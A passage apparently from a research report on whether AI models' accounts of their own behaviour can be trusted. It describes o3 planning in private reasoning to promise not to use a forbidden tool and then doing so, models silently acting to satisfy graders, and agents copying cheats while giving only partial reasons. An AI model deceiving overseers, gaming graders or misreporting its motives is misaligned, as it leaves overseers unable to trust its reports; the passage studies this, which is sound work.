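Some of these accounts are false. In one run that Højmark and colleagues describe, the late o3 snapshot wrote in its private reasoning that it would promise never to use the forbidden tool and then use it, called this "explicit deception", and did so. Its reasoning revealed the deception in this case, but reasoning is often incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent, so in at least 7 per cent a model did this without mentioning the grader. For Claude Opus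 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

A model may also give a reason that explains only part of what it did. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team's records showed it was acceptable. Acceptance did make cheating more common, but 54 of 84 agents still copied the cheat when the records contained no verdicts and no sentence about acceptance. Someone who believed the agents' explanation would have expected most of the cheating to stop in that case.

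A model can also know something without acting on it. In early trials of the fictional documents, models reliably repeated what the documents had taught them when asked, but often did not use it in their work. So a model that correctly describes the rule against cheating may still not follow it, and the only way to find out is to give it a faulty test and a reason to cheat.
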